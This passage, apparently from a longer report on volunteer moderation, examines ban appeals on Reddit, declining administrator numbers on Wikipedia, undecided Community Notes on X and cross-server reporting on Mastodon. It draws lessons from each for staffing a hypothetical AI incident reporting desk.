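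Disputes were most common when a decision depended on intent or context. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones, while rules about formatting caused few disputes. Alipour and colleagues also asked six language models to approve or remove comments. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on disputed ones. Guessing would score about 0.5. The models were weaker than today's best and were given only the comment, the forum's description and its rules. A current model given the whole conversation might do much better.

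### A form for banned users

Atreja and colleagues worked with moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing forum with over 29 million members, to build a bot meant to reduce the work of handling ban appeals. The bot replies to a banned user's first message with a form. The user has to copy out the reason for the ban, explain what happened, say what they would do differently and describe the rule they broke. They must also pick which of five sample comments the forum should allow. Moderators see the appeal only once the user has completed the form, and they still make every decision themselves.

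From April to August 2022, the bot randomly assigned 880 people who appealed to either the usual process or the form.

| | Usual process | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |

The form took a median of less than five minutes, but 70% of the people who had to fill it in gave up or never started. The form spared moderators most of the abuse, and they answered 80% of the appeals they saw, up from 60%. But the share of all people appealing who got an answer from a human fell from 60% without the form to 24% with it.

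The evidence is less clear on whether deserving appeals were lost. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals without the form and 9.5% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the counts are small, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from them for the form's effect runs from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. The form could therefore have prevented as many as half of the successful appeals.

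Granted appeals are also an imperfect measure of deserving ones. The form gave moderators more information, which may have led them to grant some appeals they would otherwise have refused. Those extra approvals could hide the loss of other good appeals, for instance from people who struggled to fill in a form in English. However, people whose first message resembled past successful appeals were more likely to finish the form, so it did tend to discourage the weaker cases.

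The moderators asked to keep the bot for all appeals. Atreja and colleagues had not arranged this when they published, partly because they had no plan for maintaining the bot.

A form like this could do more harm if people had to complete it before reporting an incident. A banned user wants to get back in, so five minutes is little to ask. The nurse who saw the wrong painkiller dose gains little for herself by reporting it, so the form might deter her but not someone with a grudge. It would be safer to accept her short message first and ask for the details afterwards.

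### When the platform does not answer

Moderators often turn to one another for help. *'Custodian of Online Communities'* (Tabassum, Mackey and Lerner, 2024) analysed 115 discussions of hate and harassment in two forums where Reddit moderators support each other. The moderator wanted advice in 63 of them and an explanation of Reddit's rules or features in 31. In another 14, the moderator only vented frustration with Reddit, for example because its staff had not replied. Other moderators offered sympathy and practical tips, which may help a volunteer to carry on but can't repair a tool or change a policy that only Reddit controls.

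Volunteers who get no answer can also stop work as a group. Li and colleagues recount that in 2015, moderators closed thousands of forums to the public to protest poor tools and support. Moderators closed thousands again in June 2023, many for two days and some for much longer, after Reddit announced that it would charge outside developers for access to its data. Several popular apps were going to shut down, including some that moderators relied on. Reddit made exceptions for some moderation tools and accessibility apps but kept the charges. It warned moderators who kept their forums closed that it could replace them, and it removed some.

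The 2023 protest was only partly about workload, since many ordinary users also wanted to keep their apps. But it shows that a platform can depend heavily on people it doesn't employ, and that those people can do little short of closing the forum. Closing a forum also hurts its members, who can no longer read or report anything there. The protest didn't settle the complaints about tools either. In 2025, one moderator told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that Reddit's changes had made the work more cumbersome than it was two years earlier.

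Discord has tried a more cooperative approach. Harassment of LGBTQ+ communities rises every Pride Month, often beyond what their own moderators can handle. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer Moderation* describes how a Discord employee coordinated experienced volunteers to help these communities. The company had already built trust and formal connections with its most active volunteers, so it had people to call on.

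### Staffing an AI report desk

To avoid Reddit's problems, the database in the earlier example, with ten volunteers and 100 reports a week, could start by assigning each new report to one named volunteer. Two people would then be less likely to work on the same report by accident, and nobody could assume it was somebody else's job. Volunteers could still pass on a report they cannot judge, but only to a particular colleague and with a note. If a report has no decision by a deadline, perhaps a few hours for physical danger and a week for most other things, it would go to whoever is running the desk that day. Each report should also stay open until every step is complete, which in the nurse's case means the desk has warned the pharmacy, told the developer and written back to her.

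With all ten volunteers, the desk has room for ten extra decisions a week. It could use these to have a second volunteer judge one report in ten without seeing the first decision. This would reveal disagreements that never show up as reversals. When the two disagree, a third volunteer who had no part in the case could decide. I would not leave the decision to whoever has been there longest. The third volunteer could also add the reason to a shared guide, so the team doesn't keep having the same argument.

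 Length of service says little about who is right.

If a report describes a danger to someone's health, the desk should warn the company while the reviewers are still arguing. Personal conflicts should be handled separately. Volunteers who have a problem with their team leader should be able to take it to someone outside the team, ideally an employee of the organisation that runs the database.

The surveys do not establish a safe number of hours, so any shift limit is a guess that the desk should revise with experience. Since distress rises with exposure, it makes sense to set a separate limit on disturbing reports. If 20 of the 100 weekly reports describe abuse or self-harm and nobody takes more than three a week, ten volunteers can handle 30 and seven can handle 21. Six can handle only 18, so two reports a week would have to wait or go to someone else. The desk could also mix these reports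 with ordinary ones, as Bajpai and Chandrasekharan suggest for toxic posts, so that nobody has to read several in a row.

Paid cover is for the weeks when the volunteers cannot keep up within these limits. With eight volunteers, the desk falls behind by 12 reports a week, which is six hours of paid work if each report takes half an hour. At the $20 an hour that Li and colleagues used, this would cost about $6,200 a year. Somebody who can reproduce a fault in an AI model will probably charge more, but even at $100 an hour the cost would be about $31,000 a year. The desk should arrange this cover before anyone leaves, because finding and training a replacement takes time. The same paid person could also take urgent reports at night and answer the volunteers' questions and complaints.

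## Wikipedia: why administrators are not replaced

Wikipedia seems to have more trouble recruiting new administrators than keeping its current ones. Administrators can delete and restore pages, block disruptive users and limit who may edit an article. Other editors can undo vandalism, but they need an administrator to stop someone who keeps coming back. Wikipedia never requires administrators to use these powers, so one who gets tired of the work can stop.

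Each language edition picks its own administrators, usually through a request for adminship. The candidate answers questions on a public page, where other editors post support or opposition. Candidates typically need about two-thirds support. Some editions appoint administrators indefinitely, while others make them stand for re-election. Many also remove administrators who have stopped using their powers.

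### Large editions shrink while small ones grow

In *Fueling Volunteer Growth*, Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 284 language editions from January 2018 to June 2025. They work for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. They counted an administrator as active in any month when that person took at least one administrative action, such as a block or a deletion. By this measure, 51% of editions gained active administrators and 33% stayed level.

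Of the 21 editions with at least 20 active administrators a month, however, 14 (67%) lost administrators, and English, Russian, Portuguese, French and German Wikipedia lost the most. Across all editions, about 16% (roughly 45) lost administrators. If that includes the 14 large ones, the share among the other 263 was about 12%. Growth in the small editions doesn't help the large ones much, because each edition appoints its own administrators, and a gain in a small edition may amount to one person.

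English Wikipedia averaged 543 active administrators in 2017 and 464 in 2023, according to *One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024), an article in a newspaper run by Wikipedia editors. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reported that the number had fallen to a record low of 411 by April 2026, which is 24% below the 2017 average.

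It is harder to say whether 411 administrators is too few, and Asikin-Garmager and colleagues did not try to estimate how many an edition needs. On English Wikipedia, the number of monthly editors fell by 8% between 2018 and 2024, about half as fast as the number of active administrators, while monthly edits rose by 31%. Logged administrative actions doubled from about 103,000 a month to 210,000, but they rose almost fourteen-fold on Spanish Wikipedia and fell by 83% on German Wikipedia. Swings this large probably come from bots or bulk actions, so the doubling doesn't mean each administrator has twice as much to do.

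### Steady departures and too few arrivals

To find out why administrator numbers were falling in the 14 large editions, Asikin-Garmager and colleagues compared how many people gained administrator rights each year with how many lost them. Departures stayed fairly steady, with few sharp rises, but ten of the 14 editions consistently had too few new administrators to replace those who left.

The researchers also surveyed administrators of six editions, and 805 of the 1,285 they contacted replied. About three-quarters expected to still be administrators in two years, and 87% rarely or never thought about quitting. These answers come from people who had stayed, so they probably make the role look better than it is.

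The logs have weaknesses too. A steady number of departures means a rising rate when the team is shrinking, since eight people a year is 8% of a team of 100 but 10% of a team of 80. The logs also record when administrators lose their rights, which can be long after they stop working. English Wikipedia had 838 administrators in October 2024, but only about 421 were active by the newspaper's count. In four of the 14 declining editions, the number of active administrators fell even though arrivals were not consistently below departures, perhaps because some administrators had stopped working but kept their rights. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their evidence when they call it conclusive.

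Even so, the history of English Wikipedia strongly supports them. According to Wikipedia's administrator elections page, requests for adminship fell from 920 in 2007 to 36 in 2016, and then averaged about 23 a year. About half of requests succeed, which adds 11 or 12 administrators a year. At that rate, a team of 500 would shrink if more than 2.3% of its members left each year. Few volunteer groups could expect turnover that low, however well they treated people.

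### Motivation, conflict and burnout

Of the administrators surveyed, 81% were proud of their work. Their main motives were helping others, fighting misinformation and keeping Wikipedia reliable, while recognition and friendship mattered less. But 95.8% had experienced conflict in the role, and 68.7% reported abuse or harassment. About half wanted clearer policies for common conflicts, and the same share named recruitment as an essential priority.

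Reddit moderators linked conflict within their teams to quitting. Wikipedia's administrators also face a lot of conflict, yet most of them intend to stay. Conflict may still reduce the number of administrators by discouraging people who would otherwise apply.

The seven former administrators whom Asikin-Garmager and colleagues interviewed said they left mainly because of less free time, conflict with other editors or administrators, or burnout. One from French Wikipedia had felt for months that they were not doing enough and that it would be irresponsible to stay. The researchers did not interview anyone whom Wikipedia had banned, and nobody who had cut all ties with the site responded, so people with worse experiences are probably missing. The questionnaire for current administrators included questions about burnout, but the paper gives no figure for how many were burnt out.

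### How a team shrinks without a rise in departures

Burnout can explain why people leave, but a team's size also depends on how many join. Suppose a team of 100 loses 8% of its members every year. It stays at 100 if eight people join each year but starts to shrink if only three do, even though members are no more likely to leave.

| New members a year | Share leaving each year | Size after 5 years | Size after 10 years |
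|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 8% | 79 | 65 |
| 3 | 6% | 87 | 77 |
| 6 | 8% | 91 | 86 |

In the third row, reducing burnout cuts departures by a quarter, but the team still loses 23 people in ten years. Recruiting three more people a year, as in the last row, helps more, although the team would need eight recruits a year to stop shrinking.

Someone who studied this team only after ten years might still blame burnout. If the workload hasn't changed, 65 people are doing the work of 100, so each does about 54% more. Some of them will burn out and say so when they leave. Burnout would then be a real problem, but one caused by the lack of recruits.

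### Why eligible editors do not apply

Asikin-Garmager and colleagues also surveyed 2,244 editors who met the formal requirements for adminship but had never applied. Such editors are not generally in short supply. Spanish Wikipedia had 13,694 of them and only 56 administrators, and English Wikipedia had 4,884. Indonesian Wikipedia was an exception, with 24.

Among these editors, 38% on English Wikipedia and 79% on Spanish Wikipedia were only slightly familiar, or not familiar at all, with how administrators are selected.

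The official requirements also vary between editions, from no minimum number of edits to 10,000, and from no minimum account age to two years. Unwritten expectations seem to matter more. On English and Indonesian Wikipedia, interviewees said that candidates need the backing of an existing administrator and that voters may hold a self-nomination against them. About half of current administrators had found the unofficial requirements difficult to meet, while 69% had found the official ones not very difficult. These administrators all succeeded, so the unofficial requirements may well be a bigger obstacle for everyone else.

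The public vote can be unpleasant. A former administrator of English Wikipedia called it "the worst week of my life". Just over half of current administrators thought becoming one was too difficult, and 8% thought it was too easy.

But many eligible editors don't want the job. On English Wikipedia, 63% had little or no interest in it. Across the six editions, the most common reasons were a preference for editing articles (66%), the time the work takes (55%) and fear of conflict (35%). Few people mentioned the selection process, though those who did felt strongly about it.

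A kinder selection process might still help, because these reasons come from people who were not interested, and the process could matter more to those who were. About 37% of the eligible editors who responded on English Wikipedia had at least some interest. Even if everyone who ignored the survey had none, about 860 people would be interested. Persuading 3% of them to apply each year would more than double the usual 23 requests.

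### Elections on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia tried to reform its process for selecting administrators in 2015 and 2021, but made no major changes until 2024. The main change was a second way to become an administrator, an election by secret ballot. Candidates sign up together and answer questions for five days, and then editors vote for a week. Every candidate with at least 70% support and 20 supporting votes wins. In the older process, which is still in use, candidates stand individually and voters declare their choices in public.

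The first election, a trial in October 2024, attracted 35 candidates, compared with 14 requests for adminship in the year up to then. The candidates were less than 1% of eligible editors, which is consistent with a survey in which most people were not interested. Wikipedia's administrator elections page gives full results for the first three elections.

| Election | Candidates | Withdrew | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
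| October 2024 | 35 | 3 | 11 |
| July 2025 | 17 | 1 | 9 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

*Offline* by Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) reports that two candidates lost in May 2026 and that the winners each had between 80% and 90% support. The Signpost (2026) announced nine new administrators on its 1 November front page, after the fifth election.

The number of candidates fell by more than three-quarters over the first three elections. Many of the first 35 had probably wanted to apply for years and were waiting for a less painful way. The number of winners fell more slowly because a larger share of the later candidates succeeded. Weaker candidates may have stopped applying, or voters may have become more generous.

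The elections have not yet reversed the decline. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2024) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation shares ANI lawsuit updates; first admin elections appoint eleven sysops* that the number of active administrators rose from 419 to 429 when the first winners took up their role. Another 15 people won in the next two elections, but by April 2026 the count had fallen to 411. If all 15 became active, at least 33 other administrators dropped off the active list in about 17 months, or about 23 a year. An election every five months with six to nine winners would add between 14 and 22 administrators a year. That is close to the number lost, so the decline would probably have been much steeper without the elections.

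The same reforms made it easier to remove administrators. Before October 2024, only an elected committee could normally remove one who refused to resign, but now a community vote can too. In principle, voters can take more risks with a candidate if they can correct a mistake later. But the threat of removal may put some people off applying, and it is too early to know which effect is larger.

### Training people to decide AI incidents

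The people running the incident database in the earlier example face a similar choice about how strictly to select volunteers. The volunteers have to tell a chatbot fault from a user's mistake, protect private details such as a child's medical history, and decide fairly even when a company complains. Strict selection would keep out careless people and those with a stake in the outcome, such as an employee of the developer whose chatbot gave the wrong dose. Open entry would bring in volunteers faster, but they would make more mistakes.

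Strict selection by existing members can let a group that already has control choose people who agree with it. On Croatian Wikipedia, nationalist editors took control of the site and used blocks, bans and fake accounts to keep it, according to research that Bluerasberry and colleagues cite. The people running the database could reduce this risk by judging applicants on how well they decide cases.

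An AI incident reporting system could also select people more carefully for tasks where a mistake would do more harm. Anyone could look for duplicate reports or ask a reporter for missing details, because a colleague can easily correct mistakes in that work. People would have to pass a test before deciding ordinary reports. Only a small, carefully chosen group would handle confidential reports, since nobody can take back a private detail once it is public. Rejected reports also need care, because people may never look at them again.

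Some Wikipedia editions already divide the work in a similar way. On Portuguese Wikipedia, members of a group that is much easier to join than the administrators can block new accounts for vandalism for up to 24 hours. Ukrainian Wikipedia has temporary administrators. Asikin-Garmager and colleagues recommend more such steps but have not tested whether they produce more administrators. Portuguese Wikipedia is among the editions that lost the most administrators, though a shortage also gives an edition more reason to try something new.

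For the test, a new volunteer could decide 50 old reports on which two experienced colleagues had agreed, and pass with at most five mistakes. Someone who gets 95% of such cases right would pass about 96% of the time, while someone who gets 80% right would pass about 5% of the time. A test of 20 reports with two mistakes allowed would be much less reliable, because the weaker volunteer would pass about 21% of the time. The database's operators should publish the pass mark so that nobody has to guess the requirements. They could also invite people who have sent in several good reports to take the test, since many of them may not know that they could help.

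After the test, trainees would still need supervision on new reports. If one trainee takes ten of the 100 weekly reports, and checking and explaining each decision takes a colleague twice as long as deciding the report alone, those ten reports take as much work as 20, and the whole queue as much as 110. Ten volunteers can handle exactly that much if they postpone their second reviews of old decisions. Nine can handle only 99, so they would fall behind by 11 reports a week while training the new volunteer. Training should therefore start while the database still has all ten volunteers.

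## Community Notes: corrections that are written but never decided

Community Notes invites users of X (formerly Twitter) to write corrections that appear under misleading posts. About 605,000 people write or rate at least one note in a month (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*). Yet 88% of all notes remain undecided, a share that has barely changed in three years (DiResta, 2026, *Briefing*).

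X launched Community Notes as Birdwatch in January 2021. It publishes the code and the data, so researchers can follow a note from when it is written to when it is decided. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

### From a draft to a published note

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that new contributors need a verified phone number and at least six months of activity on X. They start by rating other people's notes, gaining points when their ratings match a note's eventual status and losing points when they don't. Once their score reaches five, they can write their own notes.

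*Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes how notes on X are rated. When a contributor writes a note on a post, at first only other contributors can see it. They rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and tick their reasons. An algorithm then gives the note one of three statuses. A "Helpful" note appears under the post for everyone, while "Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings" notes stay hidden. X usually locks the status after two weeks, so a note that still needs more ratings by then usually never gets a decision.

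X doesn't simply count votes, because the larger political camp could then decide everything. It uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, without asking about politics, and treats every rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

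A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm uses all the ratings together to estimate a score for each note and, separately, the effect of raters' viewpoints. A note's score rises only with approval that viewpoints don't explain, so it stays low if everyone who likes the note shares a viewpoint. A note generally needs a score above 0.4 to appear.

Suppose 50 people rate each of two notes. Forty have a viewpoint of −1 and ten have a viewpoint of +1. For every rater, the overall average plus the rater's leniency equals 0.2.

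| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 40 | 40 (100%) | 26 (65%) |
| Helpful ratings from the 10 | 0 (0%) | 6 (60%) |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 64% |
| Note's score | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| Result | Needs more ratings | Helpful |

In this example, the score is the average of the two groups' approval rates minus 0.2, so the size of each group makes no difference. Note B appears even though fewer people liked it. The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the system at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and five to become Not Helpful.

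### Nine in ten notes never appear

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues analysed all 2.75 million notes written up to June 2026. About 10% appeared on X, and that share has mostly fallen since May 2024. Of the notes written since January 2024, 9.4% were rated helpful, 3.5% were rated unhelpful and 87.1% still needed more ratings.

Some of these undecided notes don't need to appear, either because they only argue that a post needs no correction or because another note on the same post would be enough. Counting posts instead of notes avoids the duplicates, but the success rate is not much higher. Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note had received a helpful one by January 2025. They also cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared.

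The label "Needs More Ratings" covers two problems. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes with this label in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, so they had little chance of reaching a decision. The other 46% had at least ten ratings but were still undecided, presumably in most cases because raters did not agree enough.

More raters would not necessarily resolve disagreement. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) describes a plainly false rumour that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared. DiResta later built an AI program to write notes about election rumours, and *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) explains that accurate, neutrally worded notes on partisan claims often fail in the same way.

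Community Notes also relies heavily on a small group of writers. Since 2024, the top 1% of authors have written 36% of helpful notes. Newer authors leave sooner than earlier ones did. Of those who started in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later, compared with 40% for the second half of 2023, 34% for the first half of 2024 and 31% for the second half of 2024. Early users of a new system are often its keenest, so some of this decline is unsurprising.

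### Does publication bring authors back?

People might stop writing notes because almost nobody sees them. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing new authors whose first notes scored just above the 0.4 threshold with those whose first notes scored just below it. One or two ratings can move a note across the threshold, so the two groups should be similar except that more authors in the first group had their notes published. Comparing all authors with and without published notes would not show whether publication keeps people writing, because people who write better notes may also be more committed.

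The researchers could only calculate final scores, and scores change as ratings arrive, so some notes that ended below the 0.4 threshold had been visible for a while. Fewer than half of notes with final scores from 0.35 to 0.38 had ever been visible, compared with more than 90% of notes from 0.40 to 0.42. To allow for this, the researchers divided the difference in the rate at which contributors wrote again by the difference in the rate of publication. They also left out notes within 0.01 of the threshold, because X lets a published note slip to 0.39 without hiding it.

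The researchers estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, from about 69% to 79%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.3 to +23.5, so the data are compatible with a small decrease, no effect or a large increase. They also tested false thresholds, where crossing should change nothing. At a false threshold of 0.45, the difference was 3.2 points, compared with 5.0 at the real threshold before scaling, which suggests that chance alone could produce much of the difference at the real threshold.

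Even a precise estimate would not settle whether feedback keeps volunteers contributing. Someone whose note just misses publication has usually received many favourable ratings, which may be almost as encouraging as success. The analysis also excludes first notes with no ratings, whose writers got the least feedback. A better test would compare people who were given reasons for a refusal with people who heard nothing. It would also follow them for longer, since someone can write a second note and leave the next day.

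Using final scores is also a problem because publication brings a note more readers and probably more ratings, which can change its score. The notes on either side of the threshold may therefore differ by more than chance.

For a short time in May 2025, a technical failure hid all notes from X's users, and the number of active contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Many people carried on, so, as Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues stress, publication cannot be their only motive. The 43% drop may mean that publication still matters, but it is hard to say how many contributors stayed away because they had lost their audience and how many because something seemed broken.

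### Hard claims get fewer ratings

Raters can choose which notes to look at, and they may avoid the difficult ones. For *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) collected 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, each with a proposed note calling it misleading. They asked 382 US adults how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check, with two people assigned to each post.

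Hard claims received as many notes as easy ones, but the best-supported note received about 6.5 fewer ratings for each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale. The drop was mostly in favourable ratings. The number of unfavourable ratings hardly changed, so harder claims did not seem to provoke more disagreement.

Corrections appeared on 10.5% of the posts with easy claims and 4.6% of the 496 posts with claims that were both hard to check and plausible. About 23 of those 496 posts therefore received a correction. At the rate for easy claims, about 52 would have.

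Wack and colleagues attribute this to effort and free-riding. Checking a hard claim takes work, many others could do it, and nobody gets extra credit for trying. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each person becomes less likely to act as the effort required rises. But the study did not vary the number of potential raters, so it cannot show that they were relying on one another. A sole rater might avoid hard notes just as much.

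The measure of difficulty is also weak. Two people judged each post, and their agreement was only 0.075 for difficulty and 0.102 for believability, on a scale where 0 is no agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the two judgements raises the reliability for difficulty to only about 0.14. Wack and colleagues reply that random error tends to hide a relationship, so the true one is probably stronger. This is a fair defence, and an AI fact-checker also took longer on the third of posts rated hardest than on the third rated easiest (77 seconds compared with 66). But it is unclear what people meant by "difficult", and they may have been judging how vague or unfamiliar a post was rather than how hard it was to check.

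Raters might also have had good reasons to pass over some notes. Notes on harder claims contained fewer links, about 0.2 fewer per point of difficulty, and raters more often complained that they missed key points. Wack and colleagues consider this a minor factor, because notes on the hardest claims received about 25 fewer ratings, while the drop in links was less than one. The two numbers are not really comparable, since a single good source can decide whether a note is convincing. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which notes with a source were 2.33 times as likely to be rated helpful.

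A few posts with very many ratings probably also account for much of the loss of 25 ratings. When the researchers used a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of such posts, the loss was about 4% per point of difficulty, or 14% from the easiest claims to the hardest. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Non-publication may itself cause some of the gap, because a visible note reaches contributors who would not otherwise have found it.

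There is fairly good evidence that hard claims receive fewer corrections, but weaker evidence that lazy raters are the cause. Difficulty is also only a small part of the problem, because nearly 90% of the posts would still have had no correction if hard claims had received them as often as easy ones.

### How long a correction takes

Notes that are rated helpful often appear late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 6.2 hours from writing a note to helpful status. The median time from the original post to its first helpful note is 15.3 hours, but some posts wait far longer, which raises the mean to 65.7 hours. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until someone writes a note and another 7.2 hours until it gets a verdict.

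More recent figures suggest that writing is now the quicker step. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers posts on which users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check a claim. The first note came a median of half an hour after the question, while the first visible note came after 7.3 hours. Of the 4,565 posts with a note, only 968, or 21%, had a visible one. These times are measured from the user's question, when a post may already have been spreading for hours, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

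*Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that posts have historically received about 80% of their engagement by the time a note appears. Wack and colleagues cite a study in which notes added within 12 hours roughly halved later reposts, while notes added after 47 hours had little effect. Waiting times for a visible note exclude posts that never got one, so they make the system look faster than it is.

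### AI writers and human raters

X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since September 2025. They wrote only 7.4% of all notes between then and March 2026, but their notes were rated helpful at more than twice the rate of human notes, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In September 2026, six AI accounts run by X wrote 55% of all helpful notes, according to DiResta. Other people also run AI writers, so the total AI share must be somewhat higher.

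Miller and colleagues found that the number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% between early September 2025 and September 2026, so there are now 186 for every 100 before. If AI now writes at least 55% of those 186, humans write at most about 84. Human output has then fallen by at least 16%, even though readers see many more corrections.

AI may have discouraged some of these people. When X's main AI writer and somebody else both propose notes on a post, the AI note comes first 60% of the time, so a volunteer may find the work already done. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% have only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw no need to write an alternative, though many of these posts might not have received a human-written note anyway. But Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* shows that the number of people writing notes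 each month had already mostly fallen during 2025, before AI wrote many notes.

Notes are being written faster, but the total number of ratings has barely grown. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). Total ratings therefore rose by only about 3% (1.59 × 0.65 = 1.03).

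X's AI writer tries to save raters' time by avoiding posts that are unlikely to get a helpful note and sometimes deleting its own notes after only three ratings if they seem likely to fail. In June 2026 it produced 52% of helpful notes while using 22% of all ratings. This gets more notes published efficiently, but it favours claims that people agree on quickly. The hard claims in the vaccine study might do even worse under such a system.

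Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers improve notes that Grok drafts, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes. Volunteers can add facts that an AI might miss, such as details of a recent event. But reading a draft and suggesting changes takes longer than rating it, so the new task could worsen the shortage of ratings.

### Letting reviewers choose, or assigning them cases

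An AI incident database could let its volunteers vote on whichever reports they liked, but open voting needs a lot of people. The database with ten volunteers can make 110 judgements a week. If it needed ten votes for a decision, as Community Notes roughly does, it would decide only 11 of its 100 weekly reports. Even with three votes each, it would decide 36.

The volunteers could instead decide reports alone but still choose which ones to take. The nurse's report might then wait a long time while volunteers handle quicker ones, such as a complaint about a rude answer, which takes a minute. The chatbot's answer looks plausible, and checking it means finding out the child's weight, the strength of the medicine and the correct dose.

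Suppose that 20 of the 100 reports are hard and take 2.2 times as long as the average report, while the other 80 take 0.7 times as long. If two of the ten volunteers leave, the rest have enough time for 88 average reports. Deciding all the easy reports takes as much time as 56 average ones (80 × 0.7). The remaining time, enough for 32 average reports, covers about 14.5 hard ones (32 ÷ 2.2). The volunteers still decide about 95% of all reports, but more than a quarter of the hard ones go undecided each week.

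If the database assigned the hard reports to named reviewers first, all 20 would get a decision, but about 17 easy ones would wait instead, and the share decided would fall to 83%. This would usually be better if the hard reports include the dangerous ones. The database should publish separate figures for hard and easy reports, because its operators could otherwise raise the overall share decided by neglecting the hard reports, which most need their attention.

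A named reviewer can still be wrong or biased, and the bridging algorithm offers some protection against bias. If someone complains that a chatbot gives slanted answers about abortion, the database could borrow the idea by asking two reviewers who have often disagreed. But it needs a pharmacist to review a complaint about a painkiller dose, because agreement between two people with different politics is no evidence that a dose is safe.

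The database should also separate reports that nobody has reviewed from reports that reviewers disagree about, which Community Notes puts under one label. An unreviewed report needs a reviewer, while a disputed one needs an expert or a published account of both views. The database should show reporters which applies, because those who know that reviewers disagree can send better evidence.

Wack and colleagues recommend sending hard claims to professional fact-checkers, but they did not test whether this works. Assigned reviewers may also put off hard cases, or guess to clear them. The database's operators could test this by assigning a random half of the hard reports to named reviewers and leaving the other half open to anyone. After a few months, a specialist who doesn't know which half each report came from could check the decisions, and the operators could compare the two halves on accuracy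 and on how long decisions took.

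## Mastodon and the fediverse: moderation shared among independent servers

The fediverse is a federated system of thousands of social media servers, run separately by volunteers, companies, governments and others. Reddit, X and Riot Games could each pay for more reviewers, but the fediverse has no owner who could do so. The best-known program for running a server is Mastodon, which works much like X.

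Each account belongs to one server. Suppose Ana has an account on a server called Oak and follows Ben, whose account is on a server called Elm. Oak subscribes to Ben's posts on her behalf and keeps a copy of them. Ana doesn't need an account on Elm because both servers use ActivityPub, a shared technical standard. Each server's administrator writes its rules and can cut off any other server, but connections are normally open until somebody closes them, so a new administrator may have to deal with spam and abuse from strangers almost immediately.

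### When a report crosses servers

Mastodon users can report posts from other servers. The moderators of one server, Hachyderm (2024), traced such reports with test accounts on three servers, mainly using version 4.2 of the software. The reporter's own moderators always received the report, but the moderators of the reported user's server received it only if the reporter chose to forward it. Mastodon's documentation for app developers shows that forwarding is still off by default.

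| | Oak's moderators (Ana's server) | Elm's moderators (Ben's server) |
|---|---|---|
| Who they think reported the post | Ana | Somebody on Oak |
| The category Ana chose | They see it | They see only "Other" |
| Ana's comment and Ben's post | They see both | They see both |
| Warning Ben or freezing his account | They cannot | They can |
| Removing the post | On Oak only | At its source |
| Suspending Ben | Cuts him off from Oak | Deletes his account, with 30 days to reverse it |

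Hiding Ana's name helps protect her from harassment, and GoToSocial, another fediverse program, also sends reports in the server's name for this reason. Losing the report's category has no such benefit, and Elm's moderators have to work out from her comment whether she meant spam, illegal content or a broken rule.

If Elm's moderators do nothing, Oak's moderators can hide Ben from everyone on Oak who doesn't follow him, or suspend him there. If Elm's moderators keep ignoring reports, Oak's can block the whole server. That ends every follow between the two servers, including those that had nothing to do with Ben, and Mastodon doesn't restore them if Oak later lifts the block. The block also protects only people on Oak, so people on other servers still see Ben's posts. By default, he can still read posts from Oak.

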